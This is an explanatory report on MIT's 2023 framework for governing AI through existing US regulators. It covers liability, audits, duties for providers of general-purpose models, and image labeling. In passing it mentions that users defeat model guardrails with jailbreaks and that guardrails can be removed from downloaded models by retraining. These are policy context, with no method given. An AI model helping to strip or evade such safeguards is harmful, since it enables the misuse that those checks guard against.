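# The MIT committee's 2023 framework for governing AI through existing US agencies

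## Why an MIT committee wrote a framework for AI regulation in 2023

*A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* (2023), by Dan Huttenlocher, Asu Ozdaglar and David Goldston, is a nine-page policy brief from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how the United States should oversee artificial intelligence. They propose that agencies already regulating an activity, such as medicine or finance, also regulate the AI used in it. They would place duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI (systems such as GPT-4, which have more uses than their provider can list), and they allow for a new agency with a narrow remit. MIT also issued companion briefs on language models, work, schools and the labeling of AI-generated content.

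### Regulation by sector, and liability

The United States has no general regulator for AI. Congress has created agencies field by field, and each deals with AI only where it comes up in that agency's field. The Food and Drug Administration oversees medical products, for example, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets. The Congressional Research Service found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017. Fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and none of those gave any agency broad powers over the technology.

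Regulators of individual sectors can still do a fair amount under existing law. On April 25, 2023, the heads of four federal agencies issued a joint position on AI, as the privacy group EPIC noted in *Key U.S. Enforcement Agencies Commit to Enforcement of Existing Laws* (2023). In *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, Chopra, Clarke and colleagues declared that their agencies' existing powers covered automated systems just as they covered other practices. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had already told lenders that they could not excuse an unlawful credit decision by saying the technology was too complex or too new. The Justice Department had argued in federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to algorithms that screen tenants. The Federal Trade Commission had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should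 not have collected. However, the statement was not binding and dealt mainly with discrimination and consumer protection.

Regulation here means rules that a public authority sets before anyone is harmed. Liability means legal responsibility to pay for or remedy harm, which courts usually decide afterwards. According to an article in Lawfare, a regulator reviews a dangerous product before it reaches the market, while the threat of lawsuits from injured people indirectly encourages the producer to take care.

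Shavell (1984) identified four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the classic economic treatment of the question. Liability works well where private parties know more about the risks than the authorities do, and it can be cheaper to administer because courts act only after harm has occurred. Regulation works better where those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or might never be sued. AI developers generally know their systems better than an agency does, which favors liability. But a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that it played a part, and a small company could cause more damage than the company is worth, which favors regulation. Huttenlocher and his co-authors want a mix of the two.

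They also take three existing institutions as models:

- The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers under the SEC's supervision. Such a body is known as a self-regulatory organization.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation, also under the SEC, that sets standards for the auditors of public companies and inspects their work.
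- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It does not regulate companies. In January 2023 it published a framework for managing AI risks.

The committee uses FINRA as the model for a possible AI regulator and names the PCAOB and NIST as candidates to set standards for AI audits.

### The autumn of 2023

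OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to an account from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory, the way business and the public thought about language technology changed with that release, which revealed a very large commercial demand for such assistants. The product kept changing while people adopted it. *Large Language Models* (Kim, Andreas and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), one of the companion briefs, notes that OpenAI first released GPT-4 to the public as a text-only model and had recently added image and voice processing. An official who assessed GPT-4 at its release would have seen a narrower product than the one on sale by November 2023.

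Officials in Washington were scrambling to learn about AI while they drafted rules for it, according to *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023), an October 20 survey by the law firm Covington. Seven technology companies had made voluntary promises at the White House in July, and the Senate was holding nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". At the November 8 forum on privacy and liability, Arnold (*AI Insight Forum*, 2023) told senators that existing liability law would work well by default in some respects but meet unusual difficulties in others.

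President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. The order assigned over 100 tasks to more than 50 federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also required companies developing certain very large models to report to the government on how they trained and tested those models. The order came between the first draft of the MIT framework and the published version, which does not mention it.

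The European Union was meanwhile negotiating its AI Act, a single law for AI across all sectors, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021. MIT EECS's announcement of the framework, *MIT group releases white papers on governance of AI*, noted that general-purpose systems had become a point of disagreement in those talks.

### The authors, the committee and the companion briefs

Huttenlocher was dean of the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean* (2019), in the student newspaper The Tech, reported that he sat on the boards of Amazon and Corning when MIT appointed him, but it does not show whether he still did in 2023. Ozdaglar was the college's deputy dean and headed the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science. Goldston directed the MIT Washington Office, which handles the university's relations with the federal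 government. He had been chief of staff of the House Committee on Science and had then run government affairs for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group (Reif, 2017, *New Director of MIT Washington Office*).

The three wrote with guidance from a thirteen-member ad hoc committee on AI regulation that they had assembled. Four members were computer scientists from Ozdaglar's department, and four came from the MIT Sloan School of Management, with research interests ranging from entrepreneurship to cognitive science. The committee also included the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the political scientist Adam Berinsky, and Cynthia Breazeal, MIT's dean for digital learning. Sendhil Mullainathan, who works on computation and behavioral science at the University of Chicago, was the only member from another university. None of the members held a post in law, although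 the project was largely about regulation and liability.

The committee circulated a first draft on September 26, 2023 and finished the published version on November 28. MIT announced it on December 11, and the MIT AI Hardware Program (2023) reposted the news under that date.

Nine of the thirteen committee members also wrote or co-wrote a companion brief. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's web page for the series, *AI Policy Briefs*, lists four of these papers beside the framework, though they do not all have the same origin. Two have the same date as the framework, November 28, 2023. One is the brief on language models by Kim and colleagues. The other, *Labeling AI-Generated Content* by Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2023), distinguishes two purposes that a label might serve: telling viewers how someone made an image or video, and warning them that it may mislead. These purposes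 do not always coincide, because much AI-generated art deceives nobody and an ordinary video clip can deceive if someone shows it out of context.

The paper on work is older than the framework and came from a separate body, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative. In *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, a memo revised on September 19, 2023, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023) argue that companies were steering generative AI toward replacing workers, when it could instead help people without a college degree do more expert work. They cite early experiments in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a set task about 56% faster than a control group, and customer service agents with an AI tool became about 14% more productive, with the largest gains among novices. The memo's recommendations extend well beyond regulation, to the tax treatment of labor and equipment, but one bears directly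 on the framework. It proposes a center of AI expertise inside government that regulators could share. Agencies that have never employed AI specialists would need something like this to regulate AI in their own fields.

The schools brief, which Goldston co-wrote, did not appear until July 19, 2024. *How Policy Can Help Ensure the Proper Use of AI* (DiPaola, Salazar-Gómez and colleagues, 2024) describes states and school districts as facing competing claims about AI with little or no federal guidance. It extends the framework's interest in audits to the classroom, calling for checks by outside parties rather than vendors. It also approves of the White House's choice of NIST as lead agency for technical standards in AI.

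Goldston told MIT News that MIT had the expertise and was one of the places where AI began. Because its researchers were helping to create the technology, he said, "we feel an obligation to help address" the issues it raised. He added that the group was not against technology, and that people who knew AI well were saying it needed oversight. Huttenlocher spoke of service to the nation and of the need for policymakers who think about technology and social systems together. These are fair reasons, but MIT also had an interest in the outcome, because the framework calls for more public money for AI research and MIT would be an obvious candidate to receive some of it.

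### What the authors wanted, and what they thought was wrong

Huttenlocher and colleagues begin from two objectives. One is to maintain US leadership in AI, which they regard as vital to the economy and to national security. The other is to achieve deployment of AI that is broadly beneficial across many fields, and for this they name five priorities:

- security, against dangers such as deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio of real people);
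- individual privacy and autonomy, against excessive surveillance and manipulation;
- safety, above all in fields that are already subject to regulation, such as health, law and finance;
- shared prosperity, so that many people have access to the opportunities and gains;
- democratic and civic values, meaning uses that fit society's norms.

People in Washington often present the two objectives as rivals. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, opponents of new AI rules argue that regulation would slow American companies while China catches up. Supporters answer that clear rules reduce legal uncertainty and make the public more willing to trust AI. The MIT committee agrees with the supporters on this point, writing that poorly overseen AI could itself damage the economy and national security, so oversight is part of keeping the lead.

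The committee wrote that in 2023 it was unclear whether and how existing law applied once AI was involved. This left providers, users and the public in a "caveat emptor situation", meaning "let the buyer beware". In the committee's view, companies had little to deter them from releasing risky systems and little incentive to look for problems, disclose them or fix them. A business that built a product on someone else's general-purpose model knew too little about that model and had little recourse if it failed.

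Seven months earlier, four agencies had said that their powers already covered AI, a position closer to the committee's than it looks. The agencies could say how the statutes they enforced applied to AI, which gave lenders and landlords fair warning. But they could not settle who pays when one company's model fails inside another company's product, because that is a question of contract and liability for the courts. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the advance regulation of such models "anemic" and concludes that, until this changes, the common law of torts (civil wrongs) will largely govern them.

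The framework contains little direct evidence that uncertainty was holding back useful AI, but one of its examples suggests it. Microsoft had promised to defend paying customers of its generative AI products against copyright claims, and to pay any judgments, if they used the products' built-in guardrails (technical measures that block prohibited uses). A seller has little reason to make such a promise unless the risk worries buyers. However, the promise covered only one kind of harm and came from one very large supplier.

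### Why not follow the European Union?

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. The version the EU adopted in 2024 bans some uses, such as social scoring. It requires "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and medical devices, to be assessed before sale, and it sets disclosure requirements for others, such as chatbots.

Huttenlocher and colleagues reject this route in a single parenthesis, as an example of regulating AI "de novo", or from scratch. Their reasons can be inferred from the surrounding text and from what they told MIT News. Technology moves quickly, so they want norms and institutions to develop along with it, and extending existing rules is the faster way to start. Medicine, law and finance already have regulators because earlier legislators judged them risky, so applying existing law to AI covers many of the dangerous uses without a new list. And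 if the same law applies whether a person or a machine does a task, nobody can escape it by handing the task to a machine. Huttenlocher called extending existing law "the practical approach" but also said the group did not think it sufficient.

Speed is the strongest of these reasons. The argument about risk does less to distinguish the two approaches, because the EU's high-risk list includes many of the fields that American agencies already police. The approaches differ more in where a company's duties come from. Under the AI Act, the maker of a hiring tool must meet requirements written for AI because its product falls into a listed category. Under the MIT plan, the tool would be covered by the discrimination law that already binds human recruiters, and the agency that enforces that law would handle it. Companies would avoid a second set of rules, but any gaps in the existing law would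 carry over to AI.

Like the MIT committee, the British government preferred to rely on existing regulators. It had proposed in a 2023 white paper that they apply five general principles to AI under their current powers. A model like GPT-4 fit poorly into all of these schemes because it belongs to no sector and has no single use by which to rank its risk.

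## What the framework asks of existing agencies, auditors and a possible new regulator

For AI with a definite use, such as reading scans or screening job applicants, the committee's central rule is that activities already regulated when people do them without AI should be regulated in a similar way when people use AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues want the same body to write and enforce the rules in both cases. They apply this to healthcare, law, hiring and finance, and to the government's own work, including policing and setting bail. No agency supervises the judges who set bail, and a defendant who objects generally goes to a higher court, so under the rule the courts would also have to deal with any risk-scoring program that a judge relied on.

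The committee expects the rule to cover many of the riskier uses of AI and to stop companies from using AI to get around the law, but it admits some difficulties. Some laws depend on intent, and fraud, for instance, generally requires that someone meant to deceive. The committee says in a parenthesis that AI has no intentions at present, although the people who develop or use it may, and does not discuss the problem further. If a sales chatbot makes a false claim that nobody at the company planned, a law against fraud may not apply to anyone.

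Agencies may also lack staff who understand AI, and would have to develop that expertise. AI can do things people cannot, such as finding patterns a human would miss, and this may justify stricter standards for some uses. Ozdaglar called these "human plus" issues in MIT EECS's announcement and gave surveillance and fake news at scale as examples.

### Medical diagnosis

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already reviews programs that look for tumors in CT scans as medical devices, and under the framework it would continue to do so even if Congress created an AI agency. Such a program has one stated purpose, and testers can measure its accuracy on a fixed set of images. MIT EECS gave another easy case, in which an AI system diagnosed patients or prescribed drugs while posing as a doctor. This should clearly be illegal, since impersonating a doctor already is.

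Other cases are harder because the federal government regulates medical devices while the states oversee the practice of medicine, as Law360 noted. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026), the health policy researcher Eric Bressman writes that a generative model that interprets lab results, sets doses and advises patients looks more like a human practitioner than a device. Utah has let Doctronic, a company that markets itself as an AI doctor, use its software to renew prescriptions autonomously. The state and the company maintain that prescribing is medical practice and therefore a state matter, but Bressman argues that the software is a device under FDA guidance. As of April 2026, the FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot or authorized any generative AI model. Utah's medical licensing board wants the state to end the program, arguing that only licensed doctors can prescribe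 and renew medicine.

Exemptions in existing law also apply to AI. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* explains. In January 2026 the FDA eased enforcement for some programs that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

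Bressman and three co-authors propose licensing medical AI much as states license clinicians. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, a model would pass tests for each competence, work under supervision in accredited health systems and then receive a license for approved functions only. The plan resembles the MIT rule in that the AI would meet standards modeled on those for people. But it would ideally involve a new federal licensing board, whereas the committee expected existing regulators to be enough in medicine.

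### Are driverless cars held to human standards?

The committee cited autonomous vehicles as proof that its approach was already in use, writing that they "are held to the same standards as those operated by humans". MIT EECS said more mildly that such vehicles are regulated in the same way as other vehicles.

Even in 2023 the stronger claim was only partly true. California's 2018 rules required companies carrying paying passengers to certify that their cars could obey all the rules of the road, as human drivers must. But the companies also needed special permits for testing and deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety at the federal level. Since 2021, its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*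 has required the manufacturers and operators it names, but not individual consumers, to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact.

The differences have since grown. In April 2026, California adopted rules with requirements unlike anything a human learner faces. The state's motor vehicle department described them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before applying to deploy a light vehicle commercially, its maker must now complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also prepare a structured case that the vehicle is safe.

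Traffic enforcement is weaker for driverless cars than for human drivers. Since July 1, 2026, police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). A manufacturer that fails to pass the notice on to the DMV can lose its permit. The violation itself carries no specified penalty, according to the Assembly paper, whereas a human driver would pay a fine and could eventually lose their license.

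Federal rules written for human drivers turned out to be too lax for driverless cars in some respects and too strict in others. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that NHTSA was planning requirements for how such cars behave on the road. Cars from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, had driven through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. NHTSA had also proposed to stop requiring a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

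The committee expected AI's extra abilities to justify stricter rules, but AI's unusual failures can justify them too. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, according to the Assembly paper. A traffic code written for individual drivers has no rule for a whole fleet stalling at once.

### Defining AI and stating its purpose

Some rules will apply only to AI, so regulators need to know what counts as AI. Huttenlocher and colleagues suggest defining it by what it does, as "any technology for making decisions or recommendations, or for generating content". They think this would cause fewer problems than a word like "human-like" or a technical term like "large language model", which is hard to define and may become obsolete. It also suits existing law, which mostly regulates activities. But read literally, the definition is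 broad enough to cover a spreadsheet that ranks loan applicants. This breadth matters more for duties that the framework would place on AI alone than where existing law, such as lending law, applies anyway.

Providers would have a duty to identify a system's intended purpose or purposes before deploying it. Otherwise, nobody can tell which regulator and rules apply. If a provider states that its product ranks job applicants, for instance, employment law applies, and customers can hold the provider to that statement.

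The committee says agencies could issue rules or guidance on how much a provider must disclose, or courts could decide case by case what is adequate. Relying on courts would leave companies with more uncertainty and risk, but it would let providers and customers work out what information they need, and the standard could change as AI does. The court approach would work only if buyers knew enough to make effective demands and could enforce the contracts they negotiated. A large hospital chain might manage that, but a small landlord buying tenant-screening software probably would not. The committee does not choose between the two approaches, but suggests that the answer may differ by use and that states might experiment in the fields they regulate.

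Requiring providers to state a system's purpose also gives them a reason to word it in a way that avoids stricter regulation. Bressman writes that companies selling clinical AI work hard to avoid having the FDA treat their products as devices. A provider might, for example, present a diagnostic program as a source of general health information. The committee partly addresses this by saying that every system must comply with the laws that apply to what it does, whatever its provider has declared, but enforcing this requires someone to find out what the system does.

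### Audits

The committee would leave much of that work to audits, which are structured checks of an AI system against stated objectives. An auditor first has to decide what to look for, such as biased results, misinformation or potential for unintended uses, and then which data to use.

A prospective audit takes place before deployment, so it can catch a fault before the system harms anyone, but the test data may not resemble real use. For example, an auditor might test a hiring system on applications from experienced workers, and the employer might then advertise a job that attracts mostly recent graduates. The system may treat the graduates unfairly in ways the test did not reveal. A retrospective audit avoids this problem by examining what happened to the real applicants. However, the auditor may then need the employer's confidential records, so the committee wants clear rules for protecting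 them.

Federal, state or local government could require audits, particularly in fields such as healthcare. Audits could also spread without a government requirement if customers asked for them and courts treated a company more severely when its system failed without having been properly audited. Outside firms, users or government could carry out the audits, and in some cases the framework would let providers audit their own systems.

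A provider has a reason not to find fault with its own product, and Huttenlocher and colleagues warn that people can easily manipulate an audit, either to hide a real problem or to suggest one that does not exist. They propose public standards, which could come from a body like the PCAOB or from NIST. Standards help an honest auditor decide what to test, but they do not stop a dishonest one from manipulating the audit. The choice of body matters more than the framework's brief discussion suggests, because the PCAOB also inspects auditors and NIST does not.

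The committee also proposes audits as one way to address the errors, biases and private information in training data taken from the public internet.

The committee is more doubtful that AI systems can account for their own results. It distinguishes explainability from interpretability. An explainable system would give an accurate, understandable account of how it reached a conclusion, which the committee thought impossible in 2023 and perhaps forever. An interpretable system gives some sense of which factors influenced a recommendation or what data a response drew on. For example, a lending program might show that missed payments counted heavily against an applicant without reproducing the whole calculation. The committee wants more interpretability but would not prescribe a method, since methods change quickly. Regulators could place more requirements on systems that are harder to interpret,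 or courts could impose heavier liability for them.

### A narrow new agency and a self-regulatory body

Some uses of AI fall outside every existing agency's field, and audits will not address all of them. For the rest, the committee writes that the federal government "may need to establish a new agency". It wants the agency's scope to be as narrow as possible, because AI has so many applications that a single broad regulator would be hard to create. The new agency could also help with the shortage of expertise by hiring skilled technical staff to advise existing regulators.

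Congress could instead give this job to an existing agency, but the committee says that agency should already have a regulatory mission and enough prestige to attract the right people. It should also be free of controversies from its other work that could complicate its oversight of AI. NIST does not qualify because it does not regulate. The condition about controversies would exclude many other agencies, since those that regulate powerful industries usually have political opponents.

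A self-regulatory organization, like FINRA in the securities business, might do much of the detailed work under federal oversight. It would develop standards and oversee how companies apply them. The framework gives this idea one sentence and does not specify which companies would belong, whether they would have to join, how the organization could punish a member or who would pay for it. FINRA's strength depends on these details. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it, their fees fund it, and it can fine or expel them. If an AI body were voluntary, a developer that disliked a rule could leave. Anyone who revives the idea, as some did in 2026, has to settle these points.

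Huttenlocher defended the proposal in MIT EECS's announcement. He said the interaction of people and machines is very complex, "so you need responsiveness", and that a government considering new agencies should seriously consider this structure. He denied that officials would be "handing over the keys to the store", because the government would charter and oversee the organization. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that companies would be regulating themselves unsupervised. But supervisors need to understand what they supervise, and the committee itself thought that agencies would have to learn more about AI.

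### Work

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration already sets safety rules for employers. Acemoglu and colleagues wanted it to limit the surveillance of workers, which is the framework's method in miniature: an existing regulator would update its rules to deal with what AI makes possible. This was one of five federal policies in their 2023 memo:

- Tax the employment of workers and the ownership of equipment or algorithms at equal rates, because the current code favors companies that automate.
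- Update workplace-safety rules to limit surveillance.
- Spend more on research into AI that complements workers, which is not a priority for private companies.
- Create a center of AI expertise in government that regulators and other officials can consult.
- Use that expertise to advise on whether publicly funded schools and healthcare programs should adopt products that their sellers describe as complementing workers.

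The paper adds that the advisers must not work for technology companies, even indirectly. It concedes that government struggles to hire such people when private employers pay so much more. Like the framework, it expresses the hope that prestige will make up some of the difference.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson returned to the subject in February 2026. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* defines a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. It distinguishes five kinds of technology: those that make workers better at their existing tasks, improve machines, automate work, let less expert people do experts' jobs, or create new tasks for people. The economists consider only the last kind unambiguously pro-worker. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance. One would guide untrained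 people through every step, so airlines would no longer need trained mechanics. The other would help trained mechanics diagnose faults and practice on realistic cases, which would make their training more valuable.

Their nine policy directions keep much of the 2023 list, including a federal AI division to advise regulators. They write that the government still lacks the capacity it needs. On surveillance, they now say safety rules "may need to be updated", whereas the 2023 memo said they did need updating. The additions include stronger antitrust enforcement and protection for workers whose employers use their expertise to train AI.

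The paper also favors looser occupational licensing and using AI to help nurse practitioners take on more of the work of doctors. It argues that licensing rules often protect established professionals from competition. This partly conflicts with the MIT framework, because applying existing rules to AI would preserve that protection.

The economist Joshua Gans objected that the definition of pro-worker technology is paradoxical. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people a skill may lower what the skill earns. He argues that education works the same way, since literate people lost their advantage once everyone learned to read, yet nobody thinks universal education was bad for workers. Gans also doubts that economists can predict which effect a given tool will have, and he sees no obvious connection between the proposed policies and a market failure.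 The first two objections are strong, but the third goes too far because the tax proposal responds to a specific bias that the paper identifies in the tax code. The case for AI expertise in government also doesn't depend on how anyone defines pro-worker technology.

### Schools

Schools have no federal regulator like the FDA. States and districts run the schools, and many lack the expertise to set technical requirements for AI. DiPaola and colleagues therefore propose mainly federal funding and expertise. They want the federal government to fund research on AI in classrooms, develop technical standards and audits, and help poorer districts buy suitable systems. They also want it to issue guidance on using AI in teaching and support lessons about AI itself. NIST could write the audit standards with the Department of Education and the National Science Foundation, and states and districts could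 then decide whether to require audits.

The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission administer laws that protect children online. According to the brief, these laws would allow guidelines or regulations on AI, but the agencies had issued none by July 2024. The framework's central rule depends on agencies being willing to act, and the committee offers no way to make them act.

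For audits, DiPaola and colleagues list six federal options, from the strictest to the most lenient:

1. Prohibit states and districts that receive federal funding from buying or using unaudited AI.
2. Prohibit the use of federal money for unaudited AI, or require audits after purchase as a condition of the money.
3. Give extra funds to those that buy or deploy audited systems.
4. Create a "safe harbor", meaning some legal protection for audited systems.
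5. Withhold funds from districts that have problems with systems nobody audited beforehand.
6. Pay for audits after deployment.

The first option would reach much further than the second, because it would cover AI that a district bought with its own money. The paper points out weaknesses in two of the others: a safe harbor has little effect unless courts would otherwise hold someone liable, and withholding funds could encourage districts to hide problems or hurt those that are already poor. The paper does not choose one option, but it supports a federal minimum standard and says schools should not use unaudited AI at all. It also acknowledges that a reliable system of audits had yet to be built, so a district that took this advice literally in 2024 would have had to keep most AI out of its classrooms.

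## What the framework asks of companies that provide general-purpose AI

The framework relies on a product's stated purpose to settle which rules apply. This leaves a gap for general-purpose systems. The maker of a résumé screener can state what the product is for, but OpenAI could not have listed everything that people would do with GPT-4, and Huttenlocher and colleagues do not expect providers of such systems to try. The committee also considers these systems riskier in some respects, because they have many uses, almost anyone can get access to them, and talking to a chatbot can feel like talking to a person. In the companion brief on language models, Kim and colleagues add that people tend to mistake fluent writing for reliable writing, even in medicine or law, where few users could spot an error.

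### Duties in place of a full list of uses

The committee's main alternative to a full list of intended uses is for the government to pick out certain uses, such as giving medical advice, and make each provider declare whether it intends them. The government could also require guardrails against the uses that a provider does not intend. Medical law would still apply to a chatbot that gave medical advice, whatever its provider had declared.

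The committee's other suggestions are equally tentative:

- Legislatures or courts "could" impose heavier liability when a provider should have foreseen a harmful use but neither blocked it nor gave users enough warning.
- Providers "might" have to monitor how people use their systems after release, as drug companies often must with their products.
- The government "could" specify which problems providers have to look for, report and fix.
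- It "could" also make providers pilot a new system before releasing it widely.

The committee says that warnings should appear where users are likely to see and heed them, and that pages of small print are inadequate. It also says that the government should require marks on AI-generated images. This is the only new duty that this part of the framework recommends outright. The others are options for legislators, and the framework does not indicate which of them the committee would insist on.

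The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug has approved uses, and doctors can report its side effects. To learn how people use a chatbot, a provider would have to examine their conversations, which conflicts with privacy, one of the framework's five priorities. The committee does not discuss this conflict, and it does not say how long a pilot should last or what result should stop a release.

### Who answers for an AI stack?

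Companies often build one AI system on top of another, and the committee calls the result an "AI stack". The provider and the user of the finished service would generally be responsible for how it works, although both depend on the underlying systems.

Suppose a small company builds a résumé-screening tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to an employer. The tool gives lower scores to people whose names are common in one ethnic group, and the employer unlawfully rejects them. The framework would treat the three companies as follows:

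- The employer answers under the same discrimination law that would apply if a human recruiter had rejected the applicants.
- The tool's provider shares the primary responsibility, because it supplied the complete system for use in hiring.
- The model's provider may share responsibility if the model did not perform as promised.

The framework does not specify how the employer and the tool's provider should divide their share of the responsibility. Kim and colleagues make any company that deploys a general model in a regulated field responsible for using it legally, even if the company hardly modified the model. They leave the amount the deployer could recover from the model's provider to law and regulation.

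Contracts could settle part of this in advance. The committee advises the toolmaker to ask how the model would handle résumés and to seek an enforceable guarantee. If the model's provider had guaranteed that names would not affect the scores, the toolmaker could try to recover some of its losses. Without a guarantee, its claim would be much weaker, since developers of general models make "few or no promises", according to Kim and colleagues. The rejected applicants would gain little directly from the guarantee because they are not parties to the contract. A start-up may also have too little bargaining power to get such a guarantee from a large AI company.

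Even good guarantees can fail to cover faults that arise when components interact. For example, a model might accurately summarize each résumé, including career breaks, and a separate scoring program might mark applicants down for any break. Together they could disadvantage women who had taken maternity leave, although each component worked as its maker had promised. The committee therefore wants auditors to examine the whole stack of components.

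### The fork in the toaster

Sometimes the user is at fault, which the committee calls a "fork in the toaster" situation. It says a good system of regulation and liability should make clear when this has happened. People can fairly blame someone who puts a fork in a toaster only because everyone knows what toasters are and that electricity is dangerous. For AI, providers would have to specify the proper uses and install best-practice guardrails against other uses. Users would need to understand the system's limits, and everyone would need to know what the law expects of providers. The committee expects the standard for a reasonable user, or a reasonable developer of an application, to change over time.

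In most cases, the committee would hold a provider responsible for how its AI is used unless the provider proves that the user should have known the use was irresponsible, and also that the provider either could not have foreseen that use or could not have prevented it. In an ordinary lawsuit, the injured person generally has to prove the case. Reversing that burden makes sense when the provider holds most of the evidence, but the rule is stricter than the name "fork in the toaster" suggests. Toaster makers have long known that people stick forks in toasters, so they would have to show that they could not have prevented the accident.

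In the hiring example, the model's provider might have banned hiring uses in its terms of service. The toolmaker should then have known not to use the model for hiring. But the provider might still be partly responsible, because hiring is an easy use to foresee and the provider could perhaps have detected or blocked it.

The framework also leaves unclear how much prevention is enough. Kim and colleagues point out that users can get past guardrails with "jailbreaks", inputs written to defeat them, and that in 2023 nobody could give strict guarantees against unpredictable behavior. The framework's reference to best practice suggests that a provider with good guardrails would have done enough, but the framework does not state this.

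### The brief on language models

Kim and colleagues divide language models in two ways. A model may be general or specialized, and its developer may keep it in-house, host it for customers or let people download it. Hosting means that customers use the model over the internet while it runs under the provider's control. The brief's table assigns duties to each combination:

| | In-house | Hosted | Downloadable |
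|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Disclosure | Monitoring and disclosure of uses; guardrails; audits | Risk assessment before release; documentation of training data and evaluation; disclosure of risks and inappropriate uses |
| Specialized | Compliance with the field's rules; support for outside audits and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail) | The same, plus guardrails | Compliance with the field's rules; risk assessment before release; documentation of training data and intended uses |

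The proposed duties mostly depend on what a developer can control. A company that hosts a model can see how customers use it, so the brief would require the company to report common uses and hold it liable if it failed to install guardrails against predictable misuse. The brief also proposes that developers notify regulators when they release a general-purpose model, which would help officials understand the market before they write more rules.

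The brief requires only "disclosure" from companies that use their own general-purpose models in-house. Kim and colleagues reason that such a company understands and controls its model well, and that existing rules for each field naturally apply. A company that filters résumés in-house would have to obey discrimination law. It might also have to disclose that it used a language model, and the brief would make it keep a copy of the model for investigators. But these rules apply only when a model is used in a regulated field. If an AI company used a powerful general model only for its own research, no sectoral regulator might be involved, and the brief's requirement to assess risks before release would not apply because the model would not be released. State legislators later gave this case much more attention.

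Outsiders can inspect downloadable models and find flaws, but the developer cannot easily monitor or update them. Huttenlocher and colleagues say that developers of open-source models should follow the same practices as commercial providers, including guardrails. Kim and colleagues warn that people can remove most guardrails from a downloaded model with relatively little retraining, and their table does not list guardrails for these models. They would instead require a risk assessment before release and make developers liable if someone used the model to cause foreseeable harm. Their approach is more realistic, but the liability could discourage open release, since some misuse of any capable model is foreseeable.

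Under the framework, a company that builds a service on an open-source model would have to take responsibility for how that model behaves. The résumé toolmaker might save money by using a free model, but it would probably have no supplier to give it a guarantee.

The brief also names five technical goals that developers had not reached, or not reliably enough, in 2023:

- Verifiable attribution would make a model support each factual claim with a genuine citation to a document written by a person.
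- Hard-to-remove watermarks would identify machine-written text even after heavy editing.
- Guaranteed forgetting would remove chosen information from a model completely, so that no prompt could recover it.
- Better guardrails would stop a model from answering certain requests even though it still held the information.
- Auditability would make it easier to find unknown faults and to check that protections work.

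Kim and colleagues thought that all of these except attribution received too little investment. Attribution received more because many of the largest developers also ran search engines.

They suggest two ways for regulators to encourage progress. Regulators could permit imperfect models at first, with warnings to users, and announce stricter standards years ahead. The United States did this with fuel economy, and the road safety regulator announced its requirement for backup cameras four years before it took effect. Regulators could also offer rewards, such as lighter liability or fewer audits, to companies that voluntarily adopted new safety features. They expect a mixture of the two to work best. Announcing standards early is riskier for AI than it was for cameras, because carmakers already knew how to fit a camera, but nobody knew how to guarantee that a model had forgotten something.

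### Marking images made with AI

Huttenlocher and colleagues justify stricter rules for images by arguing that AI makes a realistic fake as easy to produce as a real photograph. They want every AI-created image to carry two marks, one that people can generally see and one that machines can detect, such as a watermark.

Such a mark shows how an image was made but not whether it misleads. Wittenberg and colleagues report in a companion brief that the wording of a label affects which of these two things people take it to mean. Some of these researchers had surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, India, Mexico and China, asking how well nine terms described twenty types of content. Respondents most consistently applied "AI-generated" to content made with AI, whether or not it was misleading. They associated "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, however it was made. But they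 said either kind of label would make them less confident that the events shown had happened. A mark on every AI image could therefore reduce trust in accurate ones.

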